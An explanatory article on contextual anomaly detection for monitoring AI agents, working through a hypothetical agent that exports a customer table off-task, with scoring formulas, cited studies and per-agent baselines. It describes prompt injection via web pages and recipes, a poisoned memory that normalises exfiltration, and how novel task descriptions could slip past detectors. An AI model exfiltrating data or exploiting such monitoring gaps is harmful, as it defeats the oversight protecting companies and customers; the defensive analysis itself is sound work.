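# Contextual anomaly detection for AI agents: why the same behaviour can be normal for one task and abnormal for another

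## What makes an agent's action anomalous

Contextual anomaly detection looks for behaviour that is unusual for its circumstances, even if it would be normal elsewhere. The method is older than AI agents. Card companies compare a purchase with the cardholder's spending history, and engineers compare a building's heat use with the weather outside. It matters for agents because companies now let software built on language models query databases, move files and send email, and it is often hard to tell from a log of these actions whether the software should have taken them.

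Suppose a company uses one AI agent for both database maintenance and customer support. On Tuesday an engineer assigns it to move the customer records to a new supplier's system, which management has approved, and the agent exports the customer table to an outside address. On Thursday the agent is assigned to answer a customer who asks why her invoice shows two charges. While working on the answer, it exports the customer table to the same address with the same command. The two entries in the database log are identical except for the time. Thursday's export is anomalous because the agent didn't need it to answer a question about an invoice, whereas Tuesday's export carried out the assigned migration.

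Here, an *agent* is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. Each action is a *tool call*, such as a database query or an email, and includes its arguments. For the export, these are the table name and the destination. A *session* is one run of the agent on one task, from assignment to finish, and its *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of actions and results. To identify abnormal actions, a detector requires a *baseline*, a record or model of expected behaviour for scoring new actions. A baseline built only from commands cannot distinguish the two exports because it gives them the same score.

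### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

*Anomaly Detection: A Survey* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) sorts anomalies into three types, and its terms are still widely used. A *point anomaly* is unusual compared with all the rest of the data. If no session at a company has ever moved more than ten thousand rows, an agent that moves four million is a point anomaly, and a detector can flag it without knowing the agent's task.

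A *contextual anomaly* is abnormal in one context but not in another. In the survey's example, a shopper spends about 100 dollars a week except in Christmas week, when the bill reaches 1,000. Spending 1,000 dollars in a July week would be anomalous, even though the same amount is normal at Christmas. Thursday's export is also a contextual anomaly. The log already contains one just like it from Tuesday, so only the task distinguishes Thursday's export as abnormal.

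In a *collective anomaly*, a group of related events is abnormal, though each event is ordinary on its own. Chandola and colleagues describe a computer log in which a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer are parts of one attack, where an intruder gets in over the web and copies data out. Each of those events also occurs elsewhere in the log for harmless reasons. Similarly, a support agent could copy the customer table by looking up four thousand customers in alphabetical order within one session, even though support agents do individual lookups all day.

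These types overlap, since a point or collective anomaly can also be contextual when someone analyses it relative to a context. Four thousand lookups in a row would be normal if the task was to check every customer's postal address. *A Formal Approach to Anomaly Detection* defines a *collective contextual anomaly* as a collection of elements that is anomalous compared to a context. Much of the agent behaviour that people worry about is probably of this type, because an agent's steps always build on each other and belong to some task.

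### Contextual and behavioural attributes

A detector can compare an action with similar ones only after someone has decided which facts make actions similar. Chandola and colleagues divide the features of an event into two sets. *Behavioural attributes* are the features the detector tests for abnormality, which for the export are the table, the number of rows and the destination. *Contextual attributes* determine which events the export is compared with, and they include the assigned task, the agent's identity and the preceding steps. The division is a design decision, which they treat as part of formulating the problem, and it is hard to make in some domains.

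Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2021) state in *Wisdom of the Contexts* that a detector should ignore a case that deviates in its contextual attributes but not in its behaviour. If the type of task is a contextual attribute, then an agent is not anomalous just because its assignment is strange or unprecedented. The detector should judge whether the agent's actions fit the assignment, but without earlier sessions of the same type it may have little to compare them with.

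The same attribute can be behaviour in one check and context in another. Calikus and colleagues give an example from heating. High heat consumption is normal in winter and suspicious in summer, so consumption is the behaviour and outdoor temperature is the context. But a broken valve shows up as too much hot water flowing for the heat consumed, so detecting it requires treating consumption as the context for the flow rate. Similarly, the destination of a data export is behaviour when the question is whether support sessions send data to that address, and context when the question is how much data usually goes there. Their method in *Wisdom of the Contexts* combines many contexts and weights each by its estimated usefulness. It outperformed the detectors they compared it with across 18 datasets, which is some evidence that the heating case is not unusual.

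### Rare, off-task, unauthorised, harmful

People tend to conflate four complaints when they call an export anomalous, so the word alone doesn't show what, if anything, is wrong with it. Any of the four can be true without the other three. An action may be *rare*, meaning that it seldom occurs in the past record. It may be *out of keeping with the task*, meaning that it does nothing for the assignment. It may be *unauthorised*, meaning that nobody with the authority to do so approved its target, data or purpose, even if the agent's technical permissions allowed it. Or it may be *harmful*, meaning that it leaves somebody worse off.

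Tuesday's export is rare, but nothing else about it is unusual. A company may change suppliers once in ten years, so its first migration has no precedent. Yet the export is exactly what the engineer asked for, management approved it and it harms no one. Milder cases are routine in network security. Elastic's *Spike in Remote File Transfers*, the documentation for a commercial detection rule, lists end-of-month reporting among the legitimate activities that can look malicious.

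Suppose the agent opens the company's public release notes in most support sessions, including those about invoices. Reading them is permitted and harmless, but it doesn't help the customer.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells a cooking assistant to order the ingredients for dinner. The recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card, and the agent does so. The purchase serves the task, and if the card were also the one the user normally picks, the order would be neither unusual nor damaging. It would still be at fault because the recipe website had no authority to choose the card.

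An action can also be harmful without being anomalous. In another case from Siu and colleagues, a shopping agent places an order through a tool that an attacker has tampered with. The call is ordinary, on-task and authorised when the agent makes it, but the tool redirects the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. The researchers expect the false confirmation to make the rest of the trajectory deviate, and a check might catch the problem then.

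Much of intrusion detection, the field of computer security that looks for break-ins, has assumed that rare, anomalous and malicious activity occur together. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) traces the assumption to a 1987 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who reasoned that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses must use it abnormally. Gates and Taylor objected that later researchers also assumed the converse, that abnormal activity is malicious. They distinguished even "anomalous" from "rare", since a common sequence of network packets becomes anomalous when its rate suddenly jumps. In their view, whether an activity is malicious depends on the site. A military network may forbid the peer-to-peer file sharing that a university considers normal, so traffic with the same statistics can be judged differently at each. Their argument was about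 computer networks, but it also applies to agents. Whether a data export is legitimate may depend on whether management approved the migration it is part of, which a count of past exports cannot show.

### Security as a relation between action and context

What facts would settle the matter, then? Siu and colleagues, in that framework of March 2026, try to list them. They define the *execution context* of an agent at step $t$ as

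$$C_t = (p,\ Tr_{t-1},\ M_t,\ E_t,\ S_{auth,t},\ G)$$

Here $p$ is the user prompt that started the task, and $Tr_{t-1}$ is the trajectory up to the previous step. $M_t$ is the agent's memory, which persists across sessions, and $E_t$ is the state of the systems around it, such as the current contents of the database. $S_{auth,t}$ is the set of authenticated sources, meaning the users and system processes whose identity the system has confirmed at step $t$. $G$ is the permission graph, which shows which sources may access or influence which others, and $R$ is the set of permitted links in it.

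Tuesday's and Thursday's exports are the same action $a_t$ in different contexts $C_t$, and on this account the contexts decide which of them is a violation. Security is "a relational property between an action and a context", in the framework's phrase. An action is secure if four properties hold together:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{secure}(a_t, C_t) \iff{} & o_0 \in O \;\wedge\; H_{Tr}(Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(task alignment)} \\
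\wedge\;& H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(action alignment)} \\
\wedge\;& \text{for each source } s \text{ of the instructions: } s \in S_{auth,t} \,\vee\, H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(source authorisation)} \\
\wedge\;& \text{for each source } s \text{ of the data and each destination } s': (s, s') \in R && \text{(data isolation)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The objective in the user's prompt is $o_0$, and $O$ is the set of objectives the agent may pursue. $H_{Tr}$ equals 1 if the trajectory as a whole serves the objective, and $H_a$ equals 1 if the single action does. The formula also relies on one function that identifies which of the agent's inputs acted as instructions for the action, and another that traces each input to its origin.

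Suppose the agent exported the table on Thursday because it followed an instruction on a web page it had opened while investigating the invoice. Task alignment holds until the export, since everything before it concerned the invoice. Action alignment fails because sending out the customer table does not help explain a double charge. Source authorisation also fails because a web page is not an authenticated source. Data isolation may still hold if nobody has removed the permission that Tuesday's migration needed.

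The formula is flawed because its source condition is redundant. The condition has an exception that allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the objective. This exception is sensible, since a user who says "follow this recipe" wants the agent to obey the recipe's oven temperature. But the action-alignment line already requires every action to serve the objective, so any action that meets it also meets the source condition. Siu and colleagues call the payment card case a violation even though the purchase serves the task, yet under their own formula it is secure unless the permission graph forbids the flow.

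*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, July 2026), a position paper by several of the same researchers, states source authorisation without the exception. Under this version, acting on a command from a source that the deployer has not authorised is a violation. This settles the payment card case but leaves the oven temperature case unclear. The paper also changes action alignment, which now judges an action against whatever objective the agent is currently pursuing. If the web page has caused the agent to adopt a new goal of copying out customer data, the export serves that goal and passes. Passing does not make the export acceptable, because the goal itself fails task alignment. The paper therefore requires checking the properties jointly.

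The July paper's case against judging an action by its content draws partly on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, which test whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read. One author wrote a plausible legitimate scenario for each of the 45 planted tasks. Sending 30,000 dollars in instalments of under 10,000 could be a house buyer's down payment under a daily transfer limit. Adding a maintainer to a software project and triggering an export could be part of a data migration led by a trusted colleague, which is nearly the same as Tuesday's case.

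This is a good argument that content alone cannot establish whether an action is legitimate, but a weaker one that content provides no evidence at all. One innocent explanation per task shows that the action can be legitimate, not how often it is. An agent that emails somebody's passport and bank details to an outsider probably warrants review, even though the recipient could be a visa agency.

The March definition is normative, meaning that it states what must be true for an action to be acceptable. Its functions are *oracles*, idealised components that are assumed to return the right answer, much as cryptographers specify a perfect version of a protocol before anyone builds a real one. Nobody has these oracles in practice, and Siu and colleagues describe tracing an action back to the inputs that caused it as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.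 They suggest using a second language model to judge whether an action serves an objective, but concede that it may be inconsistent, particularly under attack.

The paper doesn't claim that its four properties are complete. Every attack documented in the 87 papers it analysed violates at least one of them, but this doesn't prove that no other property is needed. One difficulty it raises is an agent that copies a sensitive file into a shared repository and later opens the repository to everyone. Each step can pass on its own, but together they expose the file.

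A statistical detector has no access to such answers. It uses past sessions to estimate how probable an action is in its context, so it can rate a secure action as unexpected or an insecure one as normal. Tuesday's export satisfies all four properties, but the detector would still rate it as highly unexpected if it was the company's first migration. If a poisoned entry in the agent's memory had caused it to send out the customer table at the end of every support session since the spring, the baseline would contain hundreds of such exports, and the detector would rate Thursday's as normal.

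## Scoring an action given its context

The simplest statistical detector estimates how often an action occurs and treats rare actions as suspicious. Its score is usually *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the action's probability:

$$S(a) = -\log_2 P(a)$$

With base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the action is half as likely. An action that occurs in half of all sessions scores 1 bit, and an action that occurs in one session in a thousand scores about 10. A contextual detector keeps the logarithm but replaces $P(a)$ with $P(a \mid c)$, the probability of the action among cases with context $c$:

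$$S(a \mid c) = -\log_2 P(a \mid c)$$

Suppose the company with the two exports has logged 100,000 sessions, 2% of them migrations and 98% customer support. The agent exported the customer table in 60% of the migrations and in 0.01% of the support sessions.

| Context | Sessions | Sessions with an export | Rate | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 0.74 bits |
| Support | 98,000 | about 10 | 0.01% | 13.3 bits |
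| All sessions together | 100,000 | about 1,210 | 1.21% | 6.4 bits |

A detector that doesn't condition on the task gives every export 6.4 bits, so no alert threshold can flag Thursday's export without also flagging Tuesday's. A threshold below 6.4 flags all 1,210 exports, 1,200 of which are migrations, while a threshold above 6.4 flags none and lets the support exports through. Once the detector conditions on the task, a threshold of 10 bits flags the ten support exports and none of the migrations. Some of those ten may still be harmless, such as a migration that somebody filed under the wrong task, and how many false alarms a given threshold produces is a separate problem.

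King, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, explain the gain with the law of total variance, where $Y$ is the behaviour and $C$ the context:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid C)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C]\big)$$

The first term is the average spread within a context, and the second is the spread between contexts. A detector without context has to allow for both. In the company's log, the difference between the two tasks accounts for about 59% of the variance in whether a session contains an export, and conditioning on the task removes that part.

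A high conditional score doesn't prove that the context made the difference. If some command appears in one session in 50,000 whatever the task, it scores 15.6 bits with or without the context, and it is simply a point anomaly. One remedy comes from a 2009 dissertation by Das, which Valko (2011) summarises in *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning*. Das flags records for which this ratio is low:

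$$\frac{P(a, c)}{P(a)\,P(c)} = \frac{P(a \mid c)}{P(a)}$$

The ratio is 1 when the action is as common in this context as in the log overall, so the command above would score 1 in every context. For exports, the ratio is about 50 in migrations and 0.008 in support sessions.

### Context as just another feature

It might seem enough to add the task to the list of features and look for rare combinations. Shulman (2019), in *Unsupervised Contextual Anomaly Detection using Joint Deep Variational Generative Models*, observes that most anomaly detectors he knows of do exactly this, and that it turns the problem back into point anomaly detection. The reason is visible in the surprisal of a combination, which is a sum:

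$$S(a, c) = S(c) + S(a \mid c)$$

The first term measures how rare the context is, and the agent's behaviour has no effect on it. Suppose five of the 100,000 sessions were audits of access rights, and the agent read the permissions table in all five, as it should. The behaviour has a surprisal of zero given the task, but the task scores 14.3 bits, so the combination also scores 14.3 bits. Thursday's export scores 13.3 bits for the behaviour and almost nothing for the context, because support is the most common task. A detector of rare combinations would therefore rank a routine audit above the export.

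*Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection* illustrates the same error with height and weight. A method based on distance or density flags someone whose measurements are far from everyone else's, even if their weight is as expected for their height. A method that models how weight depends on height does not flag them.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2007) argue in *Conditional Anomaly Detection* that making sure the reported anomalies are interesting matters more than finding the hardest ones, because people soon stop using software that keeps returning unremarkable cases. An agent that handles many unusual assignments would regularly trigger false alarms of this sort.

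A less obvious version of the mistake is to score the context given the action instead of the action given the context. Valko describes a "class-outlier" approach that learns which contexts each action normally occurs in, then flags an action whose context is unusual for it. This works for Thursday's export, because few exports happen during support tasks. It fails when the context is unusual for every action. The audit may be unlike the sessions in which the agent read the permissions table, but even less like the sessions in which it didn't. In that case, there is no reason to think that reading the table was wrong.

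A company may still want to hear that an agent has received an assignment unlike any before, and $S(c)$ can report that separately.

### Missing actions and predicted decisions

Sometimes the anomaly is something the agent fails to do. Suppose the agent compares the number of rows in the old and new systems in 99.5% of migrations, to check that nothing went missing, but never does so in support sessions. Omitting the comparison in a migration has a probability of 0.5%, so it scores 7.6 bits. Without the context, the same omission scores only 0.03 bits, because 98% of all sessions lack the comparison.

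A detector that scores tool calls as they arrive will miss a skipped comparison, because there is no call to score. To catch it, someone has to define the comparison as an attribute with the values "done" and "not done", and choose when to score it, such as when the agent reports that the migration is complete.

Milos Hauskrecht and Michal Valko, computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh, worked on the same problem in hospitals, where failing to order a test can be as dangerous as ordering the wrong treatment. Their method predicts one decision in a patient's record from the rest of the record and flags the case if the actual decision was improbable. By Valko's account, the first version, from 2007, looked up similar past patients and fitted a small probability model to them. A full Bayesian network, which can represent dependencies among all the attributes, worked better when fitted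 to all past cases than to only the similar ones, but learning its structure took too much computation for more than a couple of dozen attributes. Naive Bayes, a simpler model that treats the attributes as independent once the decision is known, worked better when fitted to a small set of similar cases.

Valko, Cooper and colleagues (2008) replaced the probability model in *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems*. They used a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes of cases. If $x$ is the patient's state and $y$ is $+1$ when the doctor ordered a test and $-1$ otherwise, the score has the form

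$$d(y \mid x) = y\,(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ define the boundary. When the patient's state lies far on the "order" side and the doctor ordered nothing, $d$ is strongly negative, and the detector raises an alert if it falls below a threshold.

The test confirms a life-threatening reaction to heparin, a blood thinner. From the records of heart-surgery patients, the researchers built 34,589 patient states, one for each new platelet count, so a missing order could be scored at each count. Doctors had ordered the test in only 274 of these states. The researchers then reversed some of the decisions and measured whether the detector could find them. Of its 537 alerts, 84 were correct, a precision of 15.6%. The hospital's rule-based system had a precision of 7.2%, with 136 correct alerts out of 1,888.

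That comparison slightly favours the detector, because it found 52 fewer of the altered decisions, and a stricter alarm usually has better precision. Valko and colleagues also report stronger evidence: their detector beat the rule on a curve plotting detections against false alarms. However, inverted decisions are artificial errors. Finding them shows that the detector can predict what doctors usually do, but real mistakes may look different.

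For an agent, the same method could predict the destination of an export, or whether a check took place, from everything else in the session. Idé, Khandelwal and Kalagnanam do something close to this with industrial sensors in *Sparse Gaussian Markov Random Field Mixtures for Anomaly Detection*, scoring each variable by its probability given the others so that an operator can see which one is abnormal. But when the context includes the rest of the action, one part of a bad action can make another part look normal. Nearly every export to the new supplier's address contains about four million rows, so Thursday's row count is expected given the command and the destination, and it gets a low anomaly score. At least one of the scores therefore has to condition on the task and leave out the rest of the action.

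### Gaussian mixtures joined by a mapping

Tasks in the export example come with labels, but many contextual attributes are numbers, such as the time of day or the size of the job. Song and colleagues published a general method for this case. The user first divides the attributes into *environmental* ones, which describe the context, and *indicator* ones, which describe the behaviour. The method then models each set as a mixture of Gaussians, meaning a collection of bell-shaped clusters. For context clusters $U_1, U_2, \dots$ and behaviour clusters $V_1, V_2, \dots$, a table of probabilities $p(V_j \mid U_i)$ gives the chance that a case from $U_i$ shows behaviour from $V_j$.

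Valko explains the model as a recipe for generating data. A context $x$ comes from some cluster $U_i$. A weighted die, with a different weighting for each $U_i$, picks a behaviour cluster $V_j$, and the behaviour $y$ is then a random draw from $V_j$. Since nobody observes which cluster produced $x$, the model averages over the possibilities:

$$f(y \mid x) = \sum_i p(U_i \mid x) \sum_j p(V_j \mid U_i)\, f(y \mid V_j)$$

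A low value of $f(y \mid x)$ marks an anomaly. Expectation-maximisation fits the clusters and the table to past data by alternating between estimating which cluster each record belongs to and refitting the clusters to those estimates. Song and colleagues tried three versions. The first fits everything at once, the second fits all the clusters before the table, and the third fits the context clusters, the behaviour clusters and the table separately.

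To apply this to the agent, let the context be the number of records mentioned in an assignment and the behaviour be the number of rows exported. Small jobs and large jobs form two context clusters, with the same export rates as support and migration. If an assignment is clearly a small job, a bulk export has a probability of 0.01%. If the assignment is vague and the model gives it a 90% chance of being a small job and a 10% chance of being a large one, the probability of a bulk export becomes $0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.6$, or about 6%, and its surprisal falls from 13.3 bits to 4.1. This is the right answer if the uncertainty is genuine, but it also means that unusual behaviour is much harder to detect when an assignment is badly worded.

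Shulman reports that Song and colleagues compared their method with several non-contextual detectors on more than 13 data sets. Calikus and colleagues describe a way that Song's team devised to plant artificial contextual anomalies in ordinary data. Planted anomalies help because few data sets come with labelled contextual anomalies, but they suit a model whose central assumption is that anomalies break the link between context and behaviour. The work dates from 2007 and did not involve AI agents.

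### Conditional generative models

More recent detectors replace the clusters with neural networks. A *variational autoencoder* consists of an encoder that compresses each case into a short hidden summary $z$ and a decoder that tries to rebuild the case from it. In the conditional version the networks also receive the context. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the behaviour, which for an action $a$ in context $c$ is

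$$\log p(a \mid c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid a, c)}\big[\log p(a \mid c, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid a, c)\,\|\,p(z \mid c)\big)$$

Here $q(z \mid a, c)$ is the encoder's distribution over summaries. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the action from the summary and the context. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that grows as the summary departs from what is typical in that context. The negative of the bound is an estimate of the action's surprisal under the model's own probabilities, and it can be too high but never too low.

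Many detectors use reconstruction error instead of probability, measuring the distance between the actual behaviour and the model's reconstruction of it. Moore and Morelli (2024) object in *conDENSE* that this assumes a larger error always means a less likely observation. That assumption could fail for an agent. If half of all migrations begin with a trial run of 100 rows and the other half export four million straight away, a model that minimises its squared error will predict about two million. An export of two million rows would then have almost no error, though no migration has ever exported that many. Moore and Morelli instead estimate the conditional density directly, for time series.

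In *Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection for Low Altitude Traffic Surveillance*, Bozcan and Kayacan (2021) tested how much a detector of this kind depends on its context inputs. Their system detects objects that don't belong in a drone's images of traffic, using time and GPS position as context. They pasted objects into the images to create 180 point anomalies, such as a car on a bicycle path, and 120 contextual ones, which broke no rule but were out of place for that location or hour. The full system found 91.2% of the point anomalies and 86.6% of the contextual ones. Without time and position, it still found 90.2% of the point anomalies but only 37.2% of the contextual ones.

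This is very clear evidence that the extra inputs account for the result. However, the accuracy figure gives little information about false alarms, because the researchers define accuracy as the share of planted anomalies that the system found. A detector that flagged every object would therefore score 100%.

King and colleagues ran a broader comparison with more mixed results. They trained the same type of autoencoder twice on each of eight tabular data sets, once with every attribute treated as behaviour and once with a single attribute set aside as context. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal record. Guessing gives 0.5. Treating one attribute as context raised the average from 0.760 to 0.797. Results improved on four data sets, stayed the same on two and got worse on two, and a small data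 set on solar flares accounts for nearly three-quarters of the average gain.

Three of the eight come from computer security, which makes them the closest to agent logs, and none of the three improved. On two of them, the detector without context already scored above 0.99, leaving almost nothing to gain. On the third, KDD Cup 99, a collection of simulated network intrusions, the score dropped from 0.674 to 0.639. The automatic selection procedure had used whether the connection was a guest login as the context. With the type of network service as context, the score would have been 0.872. King and colleagues could identify that better choice only by looking at the answers, so 0.872 is an upper limit that a company could not count on reaching. Still, it suggests that the choice of context can matter more than whether to use one.

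Shulman also used the KDD Cup 99 data and reported that his detector far outperformed standard ones, but the comparison is hard to trust. In his results, isolation forest, a widely used detector, has an area under the ROC curve of 0.02. This is so much worse than guessing that its scores were probably reversed. Flipping them would give 0.98, just below the 0.99 of his own method.

### When the context is new

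Most of these methods return a number even when an assignment has no precedent.

Suppose the probability of an export is estimated by counting past migrations. If the company has never run a migration, the share with an export is zero divided by zero. A common fix is the *Laplace correction*, which adds one imaginary migration with an export and one without, so the estimate becomes $(0+1)/(0+2)$, or 50%. The export then scores 1 bit. It would get the same score if the agent had exported the table in 1,000 of 2,000 past migrations, so a reader can't tell from the score whether the estimate is based on 2,000 migrations or none.

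In Song and colleagues' model, the weights $p(U_i \mid x)$ always sum to one, even when $x$ is far from every cluster. If two clusters are equally common and equally wide, a context 20 standard deviations from the centre of one and 22 from the centre of the other belongs to neither. But Gaussian densities fall off so steeply that the nearer cluster is about $10^{18}$ times as likely, so the model treats the context as an almost certain member of it. The linear support vector machine has a similar fault, because its score can grow without limit as a case moves away from the boundary, even into regions with no data.

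Neural detectors differ in how they handle contexts that were missing from training. Bozcan and Kayacan expect theirs to fail in areas the drone hasn't seen, and propose collecting training data there first. King and colleagues reserve a slot for context values that never appeared in training, but the slot starts with random numbers, and training can't improve them if no training record uses it. Their method also divides each score by the largest training error in the same context, and a new context has no training errors to divide by.

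Calikus and colleagues describe ROCOD, a 2016 method by Liang and Parthasarathy for sparse contexts. It combines the average behaviour of similar cases with the prediction of a regression model fitted to all cases, so the regression can still provide an estimate when similar cases are lacking. Relying on the regression is reasonable for something like energy use, which changes smoothly with temperature, but much less so for agents, because two assignments that differ by a few words may call for completely different actions.

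Shulman tried to make his detector robust to strange contexts. His model of behaviour receives only a compressed summary of the context, and the compression tends to make an odd context resemble familiar ones. He tested this on pumps at a waste-water plant in Western Australia, with one pump's sensors as behaviour and the other pumps, the water level and the weather as context. When he distorted ten contextual attributes in 10,000 normal observations, the detector reported 17 anomalies, compared with 288 when he distorted two behavioural attributes.

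Shulman counts this as a success, and it does mean that unusual weather won't trigger an alert. But a detector that ignored the context completely would pass the same test. If someone replaced "migration" with "customer support" in Tuesday's assignment and left the export unchanged, a contextual detector should flag the export. The test would also need cases like this, where the distorted context makes the behaviour wrong, to distinguish a robust detector from one that ignores context.

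Valko deals with the problem most directly. He calls a case that is far from all past data an *isolated point*, and notes that tiny probabilities can make a detector absurdly confident about it. Suppose the agent exports a table during an unprecedented assignment $x$. Write $A$ for the likelihood of such a context among past sessions with an export, multiplied by how common those sessions are, and $B$ for the same quantity among sessions without one. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the agent should not have exported the table as $B/(A+B)$. If $A$ is $10^{-12}$ and $B$ is $10^{-9}$, the result is 99.9%, though both numbers say that nothing like this assignment has ever occurred. Valko adds a constant $\lambda$ to the denominator:

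$$P(\text{no export} \mid x) = \frac{B}{\lambda + A + B}$$

With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the probability drops to about 0.1%. For familiar assignments, where $A + B$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the probability stays almost the same. Valko describes $\lambda$ as a placeholder for an "everything else" class.

The correction removes a false alarm, but it also gives the unprecedented export the same low score as a normal one. That suited a hospital, where Valko did not want alerts about patients who were merely unusual. It could be dangerous for a company monitoring its agents, because nobody yet knows what can go wrong in a new kind of assignment. A high score would flag every first migration, and readers could not tell a middling score from one that indicates mild suspicion.

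It is better to report "no basis for judgement" as a separate output, alongside "expected" and "unexpected". Valko's formula already provides the quantity needed for this, which is the share of probability that goes to the placeholder, $\lambda/(\lambda + A + B)$. This share is 99.9% for the unprecedented export and close to zero for a routine one. A simpler detector could count the past sessions in the same context and give no score if there are fewer than some minimum, although agents' tasks vary so much that a strict minimum might leave most sessions without a score.

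The company has to decide what happens when the log has too few similar tasks to score an action. If the agent may carry on, an attacker who controls the task description has a reason to make it unlike anything in the log. A person could review these cases, or the company could use a check that doesn't rely on past frequency, such as comparing the action with the assignment.

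## Which agent's record an action is compared with

A detector estimates how probable an action is by counting past sessions, so someone has to decide whose sessions to count. Vendors of monitoring software tend to recommend the agent's own. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an article by a security officer at the vendor Exabeam, argues that behaviour should be compared with what is usual for that specific agent, since human standards don't fit. An employee who is active at 3 a.m. may be suspicious, but an agent may work around the clock. A finance agent normally opens the accounting system, but it may be a risk if it opens the HR system.

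This advice assumes it is clear which sessions belong to the same agent. That is rarely in doubt for a person, but for software there are at least five possible answers, and they can lead to different verdicts on the same action.

### What "the same agent" can mean

Suppose the 100,000 sessions in the company's log came from fifty copies of a support agent and one migration agent, all using the same database account. The copy at the Dublin office works partly for the data-protection officer, who sometimes needs the whole customer table to answer a regulator. It therefore made nine of the ten exports in the support sessions. The company rewrote the Dublin copy's prompt last week, and the copy has made no exports since. Today the officer asks for the table, and the copy exports it again.

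| Record for comparison | Past sessions | Sessions with an export | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential: the shared database account | 100,000 | 1,210 | 6.4 bits |
| Shared design: all fifty support agents | 98,000 | 10 | 13.3 bits |
| Deployed instance: the Dublin copy | 1,000 | 9 | 6.8 bits |
| Configuration: the Dublin copy with its current model, prompt and tools | 200 | 0 | 7.7 bits, with the Laplace correction |
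| Agent and user: the Dublin copy acting for the officer | 30 | 9 | 1.7 bits |

With a threshold of 10 bits, the detector flags the export only if it compares the Dublin copy with the other support agents. Which record is best depends on what the company is worried about. If someone has poisoned one copy's memory, that copy's own record should show the change. If the Dublin copy has behaved strangely since its first day, its behaviour will look normal against its own record, and only a comparison with the other copies can reveal the problem. Comparing the copies with each other won't reveal a fault in their shared design, because it affects all fifty.

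Comparing an action with its credential's record is the weakest choice here, because that record mixes the migration agent's exports with those of everyone else who uses the credential. It is also the easiest choice, since a database log may identify who acted only by credential. The configuration is closest to what determines behaviour, but its record starts again whenever the company changes the model or the prompt.

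The user matters because an agent may act with that user's access rights instead of its own, as Hunt, the product chief of the security vendor Securonix, points out. In the other 970 sessions, the Dublin copy never exported the table for anyone but the officer. Exporting it for a support clerk would be unprecedented, even though the instance, the design and the credential would be the same.

A detector can compare an action with more than one record and report each score separately, since an average would hide the difference between them. From scores of 13.3 bits against the design and 1.7 bits for this user, a reviewer can see that the Dublin copy is doing something that support agents almost never do but that it often does for this person.

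Records that are too broad can also cause false alarms. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier intrusion detectors for this, because they sorted everything on a computer into processes, files and network connections. `cat` and `nginx` are both processes, but `cat` typically reads files and `nginx` communicates over the network. The paper's system uses narrower identities, such as a process's name or a file's path. It learns to summarise behaviour as numbers that are similar for things with the same identity and very different for things with different identities. It raises an alarm when something behaves like a thing with another identity, and the alarm can include the closest match.

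They report better detection than six earlier systems on public data sets from DARPA, the American military research agency. However, the system monitored ordinary programs, whose names usually indicate what they do. An AI agent may appear in the process list only as `python.exe`, and even its full name may reveal little about what it is doing if the company gives it many kinds of work.

### Per-agent baselines in Microsoft Entra

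Microsoft Entra ID Protection, a service that looks for suspicious sign-ins and accounts, applies the per-agent approach to agents with an identity on Microsoft's Entra Agent ID platform. According to Microsoft, it determines a baseline for an agent's normal activity and then monitors the agent for anomalies. Only two of the six detections listed in the May 2026 documentation need that baseline.

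| Detection | What triggers it | Does it need the agent's past record? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it doesn't usually access | Yes |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Yes |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach resources it isn't authorised to access | No, only its permissions |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user with a risk flag | No, although the user's flag may depend on the user's own past |
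| Confirmed compromised | An administrator confirms that someone has compromised the agent | No |
| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | No |

The four detections without a baseline can work on an agent's first day. The detection for sign-in by a risky user depends on the combination of agent and user, so an agent could make the same request for two employees and trigger it for only one.

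The baseline detections would probably miss Thursday's export. A support agent opens the customer database all day, so the database is a familiar resource, and copying the whole table may take only one sign-in.

All six detections were also offline, meaning the service calculates them after the sign-in. Microsoft states in its general documentation for the service that offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time ones. Microsoft's reports list an agent as "risky" after a single risk event, and a company can set a policy that blocks risky agents from further access. This could stop an agent that keeps misbehaving for a week, but it is little use against one that exists for ten minutes.

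### Behavioural twins

A detector can keep a separate record for each agent only if it knows which program is acting. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examined whether behaviour alone could provide part of that knowledge, with the aim of finding AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. Such an agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary scripts.

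They describe a running program $p$ by a pair of observations:

$$x(p) = (\beta(p),\ \iota(p))$$

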